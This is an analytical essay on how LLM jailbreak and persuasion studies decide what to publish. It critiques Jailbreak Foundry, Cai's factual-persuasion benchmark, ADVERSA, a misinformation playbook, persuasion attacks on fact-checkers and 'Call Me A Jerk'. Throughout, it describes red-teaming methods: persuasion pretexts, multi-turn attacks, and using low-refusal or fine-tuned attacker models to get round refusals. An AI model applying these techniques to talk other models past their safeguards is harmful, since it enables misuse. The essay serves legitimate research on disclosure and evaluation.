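
These results weaken the case for publishing a full method and withholding only the code. Having the code used to save an attacker days or weeks of work, but language models can now do much of that work in half an hour. Reasoning models can also run persuasive attacks on other models unaided, so withholding a script hinders attackers even less.

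Missing code probably harms researchers more than attackers. An attacker needs only one useful reply and can keep trying, so an attack that works on two thirds of requests is nearly as good as one that works on 86%. But for a researcher comparing attacks or defences, a 20-point error could easily reverse a ranking. HarmBench had this problem when it had to use a substitute for the withheld persuasion generator.

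The figures a team publishes can help someone rebuild what it withholds. Jailbreak Foundry used each paper's success rate as a target and treated a large shortfall as a sign of errors in the code. On the six attacks with the largest shortfalls, an extra repair step cut the average gap from 16.2 percentage points to 7.6. Without a published rate, someone rebuilding an attack would find it harder to know when the work was finished.

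Withholding code may still deter casual users, since using Jailbreak Foundry takes some technical skill and paid access to several models. The companies that provide those models could also try to stop people from using them to rebuild attacks, although the models wrote and checked all 30 attacks for Fang and colleagues. It would be hard to block attackers without also blocking safety researchers, because both would send much the same instructions.

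Developers have less control over which model an attacker uses to write prompts. Hong and colleagues tried four attacker models in one attack on Qwen3 8B. Vicuna 13B, an open model from 2023, had the highest success rate, 61%, and never refused to write an attack. GPT-5.2 refused 14% of the time and had a 42% success rate. For this task, a low refusal rate mattered more than general ability, so stronger safeguards on the newest models would not have stopped someone who used an old one.

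### Material that is harder to replace

Fang and colleagues rebuilt attack methods from papers, so their results do not show that someone could recover a withheld set of working prompts as easily. Many of the attacks consist largely of templates, which the system copied from the papers. A team that described its technique only in general terms, without the templates, would give the system much less information. The 30 attacks also come only from papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, which both contain mostly general misuse requests.

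Prompts for severe harms can take much more work to find. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues tested a model that had undergone "unlearning", a process meant to remove hazardous biological knowledge. Their red teamers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled with the usual 30-minute limit, so the researchers removed it. The red teamers spent 240 hours in total and succeeded on 51% of 43 questions, or about 11 hours per success. The successful attempts themselves took only about 20 minutes on average.

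Most of the time therefore went on approaches that failed, and a list of the prompts that worked would save an attacker nearly all of it. That makes withholding easier to justify here than for ordinary requests, where the red teamers usually succeeded within half an hour. Someone with expert knowledge might need less time, so the 11 hours is not a general estimate of the protection gained.

Trained attackers are also harder to rebuild than scripts. Jailbreak Foundry writes code from a description, but a trained attacker also depends on its training examples, which may include thousands of successful prompts. Hong and colleagues left out attacks that need specially trained models because the results are hard to reproduce without the original training process. Still, the outside group that rebuilt the persuasion generator showed that rebuilding a trained attacker is possible.

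Small unpublished details can affect an attack's success rate even when the method and code are public. The rebuild of an attack called ISA stayed 16 points below the published rate after the repair step, although its main logic matched the original code. Fang and colleagues think the gap comes from details such as message formatting, reply-length limits and differences between model providers. In Hong and colleagues' test, the success rate ranged from 27% to 61% depending only on the attacker model. Withholding such details may make an attack somewhat weaker when others use it, but it also leaves honest researchers unable to tell whether a poor result comes from a stronger target or a faulty copy.

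## A factual persuasion benchmark that published totals and a few traces

Most of the attacks described so far try to get harmful help from a model. Cai (September 2026), in *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion*, tried to get a model to give a wrong answer to a simple factual question. The false answers are harmless, so there was less reason to withhold anything. Cai still wrote a statement limiting what the project would release, and the paper goes further than that statement suggests.

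### A target that forgets each attempt

In many persuasion tests, the target sees the whole conversation, including its own earlier refusals. Cai argues that this makes models look more robust than they are, because a model that has refused once tends to stay consistent and refuse again, which Cai calls "refusal inertia". To remove this effect, the benchmark clears the target's conversation history after every attempt but lets the attacker keep the full history. This is roughly like a person opening a new chat after each failed attempt.

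The test set has 50 facts, each with a true answer and a chosen false answer. The attacker writes a message arguing for the false answer, using techniques adapted from Zeng and colleagues' taxonomy. The target sees only that message and replies with an answer and a short reason. The more elaborate attackers diagnose each failure, then either revise the argument or switch to a different technique. The attacker gets up to eight attempts at each fact.

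Cai compared five versions of the attacker. DeepSeek-Chat served as attacker, target and judge. The target gave the false answer on 48 of the 50 facts (96%) with the most successful version and on 45 (90%) with the least successful. Cai stresses that simple, varied strategies reached 96%.

These rates count a fact if any of up to eight attempts succeeded, so an independent chance of about 33% on each attempt would produce a rate of 96%, and about 25% would produce 90%. A target that resisted two attempts in three would therefore appear in the table to fail on almost every fact. The totals also don't show whether a target gave way on the first attempt or the eighth. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) similarly criticises most evaluations for treating a change of belief as a yes-or-no outcome, which doesn't record when the change happened.

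Cai's tables also lack a column for plain questions with no persuasion, which would show how many of the 50 facts DeepSeek-Chat got right to begin with. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) recorded models' answers before any persuasion and after each turn, and also tested whether models accept valid corrections. Cai tested only misleading persuasion, so a model that ignored everything it was told would get a perfect score.

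### Whether 96% is better than 90%

The best and worst attackers differ by three facts. Small tests like this need care because the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval tends to give intervals that are too narrow when samples are small, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) explain in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of large samples follow a bell curve. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

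For simple success counts, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. With k successes in n trials, p = k/n and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The extra terms pull the centre of the interval towards 50% and keep both ends between 0% and 100%.

| Facts on which the attack succeeded | Rate | Interval from the usual formula | Wilson interval |
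|---|---|---|---|
| 48 of 50 | 96% | 91% to 101% | 87% to 99% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 82% to 98% | 79% to 96% |

The usual confidence interval formula gives an impossible upper limit of 101% for the best attacker. The Wilson intervals overlap across most of their range, so the ranking of attackers is only weakly supported.

Overlapping error bars alone don't settle whether two attackers differ, though. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against comparing error bars by eye and prefers to compare two systems item by item, because some of the noise then cancels out. All five of Cai's attackers faced the same facts, so a list of the facts each one failed on would make this comparison possible.

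In this case the totals are enough to show that the gap between the best and worst attackers is not good evidence of a difference in skill. The best attacker failed on two facts and the worst on five. The comparison would favour the best attacker most if the worst had also failed on those two facts, because the best would then have won on three facts and lost on none. Two equally good attackers would still produce a split that lopsided a quarter of the time. If the two failed on entirely different facts, the split would be five to two, and equally good attackers would produce one at least that uneven about 45% of the time. Cai also had ten possible pairs of attackers to compare, which makes a gap of this size between the best and the worst even less surprising.

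The intervals may also be too narrow. They are calculated as if the facts were independent, but a model that gives a false answer about one singer's country of origin may do the same on similar questions. Bowyer and colleagues show that ignoring such clusters leads to misplaced confidence. If many of the 50 facts are of the same few types, they provide less information than 50 unrelated ones. The totals do support the broader claim that this target usually gave the false answer at least once in eight attempts, whichever attacker was used.

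### Belief and compliance

Another of Cai's tables divides the successes into what Cai calls genuine persuasion, where the target appears to accept the argument, and "defensive compliance", where it gives the false answer without appearing to accept the argument. The share labelled as persuasion ranged from 84.7%, for simple strategies, down to 78.6%. Cai calls this a "complexity paradox" because the elaborate attacks also worked but more often produced defensive compliance.

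Readers who had only the success table could not see this split, because both kinds of reply count as successes. The belief table's 84.7% and 78.6% must have a base other than 45, 46, 47 or 48 facts, because no whole number out of any of those totals rounds to either figure. The base might be all the successful messages, or the figures might be averages over several runs. If the base is still about that size, the six-point gap is roughly three replies and the uncertainty, by the usual formula, is about 16 points in either direction, so the paradox could easily be due to chance.

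It is also unclear what it would mean for a model to be persuaded. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) leaves open whether language models have beliefs and makes claims only about the beliefs they express. It notes that a model may agree with the person it is talking to but answer differently in a neutral setting. In Cai's design, nothing the target accepts can last beyond a single reply, because the next conversation starts from nothing, so "genuine persuasion" can only describe how one reply reads. A follow-up question in the same conversation would be a stronger test, since a target that was only going along with the attacker might return to the true answer.

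The judge that labels each reply is the same model as the target. Arawjo lists preferences for their own output, longer replies and more confident replies among the known biases of model judges. A constant bias would shift all five attackers' figures together, but a bias that varies with the attack would be worse. If the judge is more likely to label a reply compliant when the attacker's message is complicated, the results will show a complexity paradox even if the target responds to every attack in the same way.

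Arawjo recommends a correction called prediction-powered inference. The judge scores every reply, people score a random sample of them, and the average difference between the two sets of scores is used to adjust the judge's total. Suppose people read 25 of the replies to one attacker, and the judge's persuasion rate on those 25 was 20 percentage points higher than theirs. A figure of 84.7% would then fall to about 65%, with a wider interval because the sample is small. Arawjo's software doesn't apply the correction with fewer than 15 human labels.

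Showing that a judge usually agrees with people is not enough. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, a judge with "substantial" agreement with human raters still produced a result that looked highly significant but was entirely false. Outsiders could apply the correction to Cai's benchmark themselves, but only if they had the replies.

### What the printed examples reveal

Cai's appendix contains two examples of successful attacks, both by an attacker called Hybrid. They are short enough to check by hand, and they raise doubts that the tables alone would not.

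One question was about which country an Australian singer comes from, and the other was about the religion of Christian worship, so its wording contained the answer. Both times, the attacker argued that a term in the question had a special meaning that would make the false answer correct. The target eventually gave the false answer to each question, and the judge labelled both replies as persuasion.

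Both replies are qualified, however. The target attributed its answer to the attacker's definition and did not claim that the singer comes from somewhere else in the ordinary sense. A reader could reasonably call this compliance, or an answer to a different question. The judge also noted in its explanations that the target was working within the supplied definition. Two examples can't show how often this happened, but Cai chose them to illustrate the method, and they are at best borderline cases of belief.

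The worship example also raises a question about what counted as a success. On the third attempt, the target gave the false answer and explained that the argument supported it under the supplied definition, but the trace records a failure. On the fifth, the target gave the same answer for much the same reason, in somewhat less detached language, and the trace records a success. Someone judging only the answers would have recorded a success on the third attempt.

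This didn't change the total for that fact, because the attacker succeeded anyway. But if the target gave only hedged false answers about another fact, the success table may list the target as having resisted. The true success rate could be higher than Cai reports if hedged answers count, though the share of genuine persuasion could be much lower if they don't count as belief.

The fifth message in that example also reuses the pair of techniques and much of the wording from the first, which had failed. The changes may explain why the fifth succeeded, or the target may have answered differently by chance. Cai could have distinguished between these explanations by sending each message several times. Without those repeats, a reader can't tell whether the attacker learned from its failures, and learning from them is the main reason to build an attacker with a memory.

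The benchmark allowed for up to 2,000 messages (50 facts, eight attempts and five attackers), and the appendix prints seven. None comes from a fact on which all eight attempts failed. Two of the seven succeeded, but the judge labelled neither as compliance. An example of compliance would have been especially useful because it would have shown readers what the judge counted as such.

### Which model Cai tested

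Cai identifies the target only as DeepSeek-Chat and gives no version or run dates. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), that name referred to an updated V3 from March 2025, V3.2 from December 2025 and a mode of V4 Flash by April 2026. DeepSeek scheduled the name for withdrawal on 24 July 2026, about two months before Cai's paper appeared, and has since retired V4 Flash as well.

The results could therefore describe any of several models. Cai could easily have stated the version and dates without helping attackers, and doing so would have made the published totals considerably more useful.

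### The release statement and the release

According to Cai's release statement, the paper reports aggregated outcomes and selected excerpts, and releases no prompt templates optimised for misuse. However, the paper's appendix and abstract describe a broader release.

| Cai's release statement | What Cai published | What the statement leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregated outcomes | Tables of success and belief for five attackers | What the belief percentages are shares of; which model produced them |
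| Selected excerpts | Two complete attack traces, with seven attacker messages uncut | That the excerpts are whole prompts; how Cai selected them |
| No templates optimised for misuse | Code and dataset, which the abstract says are on GitHub | Whether the code includes the attacker's instructions |

Although the two examples in the appendix are called "excerpts", they include every attacker message in full. The appendix also gives the target's replies, the techniques used and a note after each failure on what to change next. Only the judge's labels are incomplete, because Cai doesn't report them for failures.

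The phrase about templates is harder to assess. The last message in each example is an optimised prompt, but it concerns one particular fact, so it isn't a template that could be reused unchanged for another. An argument about a singer's nationality is also hardly optimised for misuse. The statement, read literally, may well be true of the appendix.

The code matters more than the dataset, which is a list of facts with right and wrong answers and would be of little use to anyone with bad intentions. Code that could rerun the benchmark would need the instructions that tell the attacker model how to argue, diagnose a failure and revise. Those instructions are templates that would work with any claim a user supplied. If the repository includes them, Cai has published the generator, the part that Zeng and colleagues withheld. If Cai removed them, other researchers can't reproduce the attack without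 writing their own. The release statement should make clear which is the case.

### Whether harmless facts justify the release

There is a good case for publishing all of it, because seven more messages about trivia would give an attacker almost no extra help. The attacker already has the falsehood, and the approach was not new. Xu (2024), in *The Earth is Flat because*, had already paired factual questions with generated persuasive misinformation. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) reported experiments in which four models took turns persuading one another of false facts from CounterFact, an existing dataset.

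The case is weaker for the code, because the test facts are harmless but the same method could be used to argue for a false claim about a drug dose or a polling date. A false answer in the attacker's own chat window still harms nobody until it reaches someone else. The attacker could circulate the answer, or put the persuasive text on a web page that other people's assistants will read. Cai's design most closely resembles the second use, because an assistant that comes across such a page has no memory of earlier attempts.

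The code's usefulness to such an attacker depends on how much better the method works than simply asking a language model for a persuasive paragraph. Cai's results suggest the advantage is small, since simple strategies did at least as well as elaborate ones. That is a reasonable argument for releasing the code, and a better one than the statement's suggestion that the code contains little to misuse.

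The release is therefore defensible, but the statement describes it poorly. Other researchers may reuse the statement's wording for prompts that really are dangerous, and might then believe that "selected excerpts" covers complete working attacks. Reviewers who read the statement but not the appendix could make the same mistake.

A precise statement would fit in a short paragraph. It would mention that the paper prints two complete traces, with an explanation of how Cai chose them. It would list the contents of the repository, including whether the attacker's instructions and the remaining traces are there. It would then give the actual reason for publishing: the false answers are harmless, similar material is already available, and the elaborate attacker had no clear advantage over a simple one. It would also acknowledge that someone could use the code with more harmful claims.

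Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, ask for transparency standards that cover both prompt design and the analysis of transcripts. For a benchmark like Cai's, the replies would be the most useful transcripts to add. The five attackers' totals imply between 228 and 237 broken facts, and the winning reply for each contains only an answer and a sentence or two of explanation. Readers could use these replies to check the judge's labels, recalculate the share of apparent belief and compare the attackers fact by fact. The replies would reveal some of the attackers' arguments, since both printed successes repeat the definition the attacker supplied, but they would reveal less than the two complete traces that Cai printed.

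## ADVERSA and the release of conversation records without attack prompts

Cai printed two complete attacks but gave only totals for the rest. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) did nearly the opposite, publishing scores for every reply but withholding the messages that prompted those replies. The March 2026 paper describes a pilot study that one researcher ran without institutional funding.

### Fifteen conversations

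The targets were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The attacker had one conversation of up to ten rounds with each model for each of five objectives: a phishing email, a fake academic abstract, two pieces of malicious code and a violation of privacy. Unlike Cai's target, these models could see everything said so far. The attacker saw their replies but not the scores.

Zeng and colleagues had already found GPT-4 unreliable as an attacker. In Owiredu-Ashley's early tests, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write an attack, and *ATTCK-R* (2026) reports refusals from most of the models tried as attackers. Owiredu-Ashley therefore fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 10,724 examples, some of them from AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench.

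The three target models also served as judges. Each scored every reply from 1 (an outright refusal) to 5 (complete, directly usable content), with 3 for general information that nobody could act on. If the median score was 4 or 5, the conversation ended and counted as a jailbreak.

Four of the 15 conversations ended that way, or 26.7%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 11% to 52%. Claude failed in two of its five conversations, and the other two models failed in one each. With five conversations per model, the intervals run from 12% to 77% for Claude and from 4% to 62% for the others, so the results can't be used to rank the three models. Owiredu-Ashley warns that one conversation per pairing of model and objective doesn't establish a stable property of any model. The original plan was to run 6,000 conversations, but that would have cost too much.

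### What the scores add to the total

Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues (2026) later presented the study at the IEEE SERA conference. Their paper includes a grid of all 112 consensus scores, with no attack text. The table below comes from counting the grid's entries and adding the attacker's refusals.

| Target | Jailbreaks | Jailbreaks in round 1 | Conversations that reached 3 or more | Replies scored | Attacker refusals |
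|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 of 5 | 2 | 3 of 5 | 32 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 5 | 1 | 2 of 5 | 38 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 of 5 | 0 | 3 of 5 | 42 | 0 |
| All | 4 of 15 | 3 | 8 of 15 | 112 | 3 |

Three of the four successes came in the first round, so a test that sent one message per objective would have found 3 of 15, or 20%. Up to nine more rounds in the other 12 conversations added one success. A reader who saw only the overall rate of 26.7% might wrongly attribute most of the successes to the attacker's persistence.

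The grid also lets readers apply a different threshold without repeating the experiment. If partial compliance counts as a failure, the rate doubles to 8 of 15, and GPT-5.2 ties with Claude. Researchers often disagree about what should count as a successful attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) found six approaches to defining harmfulness across 76 red-teaming studies.

One of the study's claims needs a small correction for the same reason. Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues write that the conversations without a jailbreak settled at scores of 1 and 2 by rounds 6 to 10, but two of those 11 conversations reached a 3 in round 7, so the claim holds only from round 8. The average score in these conversations did fall, from 1.9 at the first scored reply to 1.3 at the last.

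The attacker's refusals made Gemini's test weaker. When the attacker refused to write a message, Gemini had nothing to resist, but the round still counted towards the limit of ten. This happened twice in one malicious-code conversation and once in the other. Owiredu-Ashley describes the loss as three of Gemini's ten possible turns, but Gemini's five conversations reportedly averaged 8.2 rounds, or 41 in total, so the loss was about 7%. Gemini still resisted eight attacks in one of the affected conversations and nine in the other. At worst, if the missing messages would have succeeded in both, Gemini would have been jailbroken in three of five conversations instead of one. A table of rates would show Gemini and GPT-5.2 level at 20% but would leave out the refusals.

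The scores are noisy. Pairs of judges agreed on the score for 41% to 60% of replies. Two judges scoring at random, in the proportions the panel used overall, would agree about 38% of the time, so the least consistent pair, Claude and Gemini, may have done little better than chance. Most of the disagreement was over whether a refusal deserved a 1 or a 2, which doesn't affect the jailbreak rate. All three judges gave at least a 4 to each of the four successful jailbreaks. The jailbreak count is therefore more reliable than the small changes in score between rounds, and readers can tell this because the study reports how the judges differed.

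An attacker could use per-round scores to identify the pairings that failed immediately, and could infer that opening a new conversation may work better than arguing with a model that has already refused. But the scores come from only one conversation per pairing, so they are a much weaker guide than the heat map of persuasion techniques that Zeng and colleagues published, where each cell covered 60 prompts.

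### What the author released

The release promised in the March paper includes the evaluation code, the conversation logs, the scores and the judges' written reasons. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the descriptions of two objectives and the successful attack prompts, arguing that the prompts' exact wording could help attackers without a matching benefit to research. Researchers can request the full material, except that for those two objectives only summaries are available, and only to "verified AI safety researchers". The paper gives no criteria for verification.

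The *ADVERSA* record on Zenodo, a public archive, holds the manuscript and links to a GitHub repository for the code and logs. Neither the paper nor the record explains how the author separated the logs from the prompts. As the system writes them, each log entry contains the attacker's message, the target's reply, and each judge's score and reasons. Publishing the logs without the prompts means editing every entry, and the paper's descriptions of the release leave three things open:

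- **Which prompts are missing.** The abstract describes all attack prompts as withheld, while the ethics section mentions only those that produced jailbreaks. Under the narrower reading, the logs could still contain more than 100 messages from a trained attacker. Some of them might succeed on a second try.
- **Whether the successful replies are there.** Owiredu-Ashley writes that the generated content "was not distributed", but also promises the conversation logs without excepting any replies. A reply that scored 5 is by definition ready to use. Someone who wants a working attack script and finds it in a log has no need of the prompt.
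- **Whether the attacker is public.** The paper's list of contributions includes the fine-tuned attacker model among the released infrastructure, but a later item listing what the author released leaves it out.

The third matters most, because anyone with the trained attacker could give it a published objective and get a new opening message, which was all that three of the four successes required. If the attacker were public, withholding four prompts would protect very little. Zeng and colleagues, by contrast, withheld their trained paraphraser and published sample prompts. If Owiredu-Ashley kept the attacker private, withholding the prompts makes more sense, though the paper names the base model and the sources of the training data, and the training took only about ten hours on one graphics processor.

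The paper doesn't discuss how withholding the two objectives limits what readers can learn from its results. Neither objective produced a jailbreak, but one, a malicious-code request, accounts for seven of the ten replies with a consensus score of 3, and readers can't tell what kind of partial help Claude and GPT-5.2 gave. All three models resisted the other, the privacy objective. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that indirect framing works less well there because such requests need specific personal information. The models may not have had that information, and without the objective's description, readers can't tell whether the models refused or were unable to answer.

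### Whether a reply gives away the prompt

In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reconstruct a prompt from a single reply. On replies from a small Qwen model, it scored about 65 out of 100 for recovering the exact wording. On replies from GPT-4o, it missed most of the wording but recovered much of the meaning. The fine-tuning used prompts of only 25 to 30 tokens (words or parts of words), whereas the ADVERSA attacker could write up to 512 tokens per message. A target's reply also depends on earlier rounds, so recovering an ADVERSA prompt word for word looks unlikely.

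Removing the prompts from a log but leaving the replies untouched protects the prompts' wording much better than the idea behind them. A chat model often restates the situation it has been given before it helps or refuses, which can reveal the pretext. An attacker rarely needs the exact words and can have a language model write a new message around that pretext.

Judges' reasons can leak in the same way. GPT-5.2 refused the phishing request in the first round and complied in the second, after the attacker recast it as a security-awareness exercise. Owiredu-Ashley presents this as the study's only case of an attacker adapting successfully. Yet Gemini, as judge, gave the first-round refusal a 2 because the reply had acknowledged "the security awareness context". Either the attacker had already used that pretext in round 1, or GPT-5.2 raised the subject itself, perhaps by offering a safer alternative,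 and the attacker took it up. In the first case, the attacker would have adapted much less than the study suggests. The attacker's opening message would show which happened.

The two versions of the study also differ on whether the judges saw only the current reply, as in the March paper, or the whole conversation, as in the conference version. If the conference version is correct, the judges' reasons may describe the withheld prompts directly, and outsiders can't repeat the scoring without those prompts.

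The falling scores raise a similar problem, because they could partly reflect weaker attacks. Owiredu-Ashley interprets them as a sign that the targets noticed persistent bad intent and became more resistant. In preliminary runs of 30 rounds, however, the attacker gradually dropped its objective and began thanking the target for its thoughtful insights, which Owiredu-Ashley calls attacker drift. This appeared after about 15 rounds, and the author then shortened the conversations and told the attacker not to copy the target's tone. Milder drift could still have lowered the later scores, because a polite message with no attack in it gives the target nothing harmful to comply with. Checking this would require reading the unsuccessful prompts, which carry less risk than the successful ones. A sample from the last few rounds would probably be enough.

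The paper still discloses much of what an attacker would want. Owiredu-Ashley names the pretext that worked for each model and objective, and Promptfoo repeats these pretexts model by model in *Multi-Turn Guardrail Degradation*, an entry in its catalogue of AI vulnerabilities. Promptfoo calls them "documented reproducible attack structures" but also notes that no independent reproduction is documented.

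### Telling developers about a known technique

Owiredu-Ashley did not notify any of the three developers before publication. The stated reason is that academic and simulation pretexts are widely known and not specific to these models, so the study had found no new technical vulnerability.

There are reasonable arguments for not giving the developers advance notice. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have known for years that a professional pretext can get a harmful request past a model. Advance notice mainly gives a developer time before an attack becomes public, and these prompts stayed private. The evidence was also weak, since each success was observed only once and a developer that tried the same prompt might have got a refusal. The harms were fairly modest too. A researcher working alone could reasonably decide that reporting four one-off results wasn't worth the effort, especially if every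 red-teaming study that used a familiar pretext had to do the same.

However, a developer can know a technique well and still miss the next message that uses it. Young (2025) tested ten guardrail models, which screen messages for harmful content, on prompts from public benchmarks and on new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, got 91.0% of the public prompts right and 33.8% of the new ones. The new prompts may have been harder in other ways, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole gap. Still, a developer that has trained against published examples can't assume that it has covered other attacks of the same kind.

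Owiredu-Ashley's two decisions are also in tension. There was little reason to withhold the exact prompts unless their wording might help an attacker more than the known pretexts already do. But if it might, the developer would also learn something new from the wording, namely that its current model complied fully with this particular message.

Other teams have reported prompts to developers without requiring them to be novel. Chao and colleagues shared theirs with leading AI companies before publishing, although they argued that attackers could already produce such prompts themselves. ADVERSA publicly disclosed which pretext had worked on which model, but the developers received no private report of the prompts. They could request the prompts from the author only after coming across the paper.

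When a technique is already familiar, there is little reason to delay a paper for 90 days, since the developer has no single flaw to repair and readers learn little that is new, but the developer should still receive a report. All three developers had channels for receiving reports, and a short one sent on the day of publication, with the four conversations, their dates and the model settings, would have been enough. Three of the prompts were opening messages, so Owiredu-Ashley could also have tried each one in ten new conversations and reported how often it worked. Developers could then have judged whether a prompt was a dependable bypass or had worked once by chance, and the same counts would have improved the paper.

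## Persuasion studies that made opposite release decisions

Persuasive language models also matter to misinformation researchers. The text these models write may be meant for a person, for software that screens what people see, or for a chatbot. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 cover these cases, and their authors disagreed about what to publish.

### A misinformation playbook

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, asked whether learning the persuasion strategies common in misinformation helps people and models recognise it. They had GPT-4o label the tactics in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. Two researchers then sorted the labels into 48 strategies, which the team arranged in 13 groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims. Some groups occurred together more often than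 chance would predict, such as conspiracy theories with fear and fabricated information.

The team used these results to write a briefing that describes the 13 groups, how common each is and which ones go together. The full version adds a reminder that persuasive wording doesn't make a claim false. To test the briefing, the team had GPT-4o mini play 50 different survey respondents and rate the believability of 240 false claims and 40 true ones on a scale from 1 to 7. It rated the true claims 0.77 points higher than the false ones without a briefing, and 2.06 points higher with the full version.

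The same briefing helped people much less. Among 749 American adults, the gap was 0.23 points wider with the full briefing than with none, a difference that was not statistically significant. On claims about unfamiliar topics, the gap was 0.42 points wider (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80). Belief in true claims did not fall.

The team then had GPT-4o act as an attacker and write 2,000 false claims about 20 events, giving it varying amounts of the playbook. 100 simulated readers rated the claims. Average believability rose from 2.68 for claims written without the playbook to 2.94 for claims written with its general patterns. Guo and colleagues used only simulated readers, partly because they thought it inappropriate to show human participants so much deliberately persuasive false content.

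Once a journal accepts the paper, the team plans to deposit the aggregated results, the 280 claims from the main experiments, the models' ratings, de-identified participant data and the analysis code. It withholds the briefings, the prompts and scripts for writing strategy-guided claims, the 2,000 claims and the labelled corpus. Researchers can apply for these, and the team will consider each applicant's credentials, purpose and commitment to limiting misuse. Guo and colleagues accept that the tactics are already widely used, but say that organising them in one place may make them easier to use.

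Much of that organising is in the paper. The supplement defines all 48 strategies and gives their frequencies, and a figure shows the pairings the briefings draw on. A capable language model could turn this into a generation prompt. The fact-checked claims are also public, and the team plans to release the prompts that labelled them, so anyone willing to pay for the model calls could build something close to the withheld corpus. Withholding the scripts and finished claims still makes an attacker do this work, but it doesn't keep the strategies secret.

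The decision to withhold the briefings is harder to defend, because they are also the proposed defence. Schools, social media companies and teams that want to repeat the human experiment have to apply to use them. The attacker test also gives some reason to release them. Simulated readers with the full briefing rated the most believable group of claims written with the playbook 0.32 points lower than unbriefed readers rated claims written without it. But a briefing only helps people who have seen it, and most people who come across a false claim online won't have.

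### An attack on automated fact-checkers

Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, tried to fool automated fact-checkers instead of people. These systems retrieve evidence about a claim, and a classifier then decides whether the claim is true or false. The team had Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, rewrite claims from two public test sets, FEVER and FEVEROUS, using 23 persuasion techniques. Annotators checked 690 of the rewrites to see whether true claims had stayed true and false ones false. The team dropped eight techniques whose rewrites failed too often.

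The study compares a blind attacker, who picks a technique at random, with an attacker with query access, who can test every rewrite on the classifier and use the most damaging one. On FEVER, with the correct evidence supplied, the main classifier's accuracy was 94.3% on the original claims, 76.4% against the blind attacker and 16.4% against the attacker with query access. Replacing words with synonyms, the strongest of the older attacks in that test, left accuracy at 84.5%. Persuasive rewrites also made it harder for the software to find the right evidence.

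The blind attack was less useful for spreading falsehoods than it appears from these accuracy figures. Of the false claims the classifier had originally caught, the blind attacker got only 7% past it on FEVER and 4% on FEVEROUS. Most of the new errors were true claims the classifier now rejected. With query access, the attacker got 76% and 43% of the false claims through. An operator could therefore remove much of the danger by limiting how often outsiders can test claims on the system.

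Leite and colleagues released their attack code under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, and printed their prompt templates in an appendix. They acknowledge that someone could use the method to get disinformation past automated checks. They argue that exposing the weakness helps others build defences, and that the techniques come from earlier published work on propaganda.

Guo and colleagues map their strategies onto published lists of the same kind. The two teams therefore used similar strategies and agreed that these were already public, but only Leite and colleagues treated this as a reason to release the attack.

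Their argument applies better to the techniques than to the attack, which they claim is the first to turn persuasion techniques systematically against fact-checking systems. The paper also ranks the techniques. With evidence supplied, vague wording got 38% of false claims past the classifier on FEVER, while emotionally loaded language got 4% past it. Like the heat map that Zeng and colleagues published, this ranking shows an attacker which techniques to try first.

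The benefit to defenders is a better reason for the release. The team left defences to later work, and anyone training a more resistant classifier will need many persuasive rewrites, which the code can produce. The team attacked classifiers it had trained itself, so the results exposed no company's live service. The method is also simple enough that withholding the code would barely have delayed a competent attacker.

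### Choosing a milder request

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, avoided part of the problem by making fairly harmless requests. They asked GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. For each of seven classic principles of persuasion, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control of similar length and tone. For authority, for example, the persuasive prompt said that a famous AI developer had vouched for the request, while the control said that a man who knew nothing about AI had. Across 28,000 conversations, the model complied with 33.3% of the control prompts and 72.0% of the persuasive ones.

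The paper prints the prompts for both requests, the judge's instructions, and sample replies, including some of the lidocaine instructions. The team's web page for the study also shows the insult prompts next to their controls.

Publishing the insults puts nobody at risk, since the user asked for them. The lidocaine replies are less clearly harmless, but they may be of little use. The judge was asked only whether the model had explained the synthesis, not whether the explanation was correct. Because the team published the replies, readers can see that the printed samples describe different routes.

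A mild request does less to make the prompt safe. The authority prompts for the two requests are almost identical apart from the request itself, and anyone could substitute a more dangerous one. Whether it would still work is uncertain, because even these two requests gave very different results:

| Principle | Insult: control to persuasive | Lidocaine: control to persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9% to 72.4% | 4.7% to 95.2% |
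| Commitment (a smaller, related request first) | 18.8% to 100% | 0.7% to 100% |
| Liking (praise for the model) | 28.3% to 49.6% | 99.9% to 99.6% |
| Social proof (other models have complied) | 90.4% to 95.8% | 1.0% to 17.5% |

Praise worked fairly well on requests for insults but made no difference on requests about lidocaine, because the model almost always complied with the control prompt too. Because the effect varies by request, attackers can rely on it less, but a study of mild requests can also mislead developers about serious ones.

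Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues seem to have reached a similar view. For *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), they dropped the insult request and asked about six regulated substances, including a steroid and an opioid. Across 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

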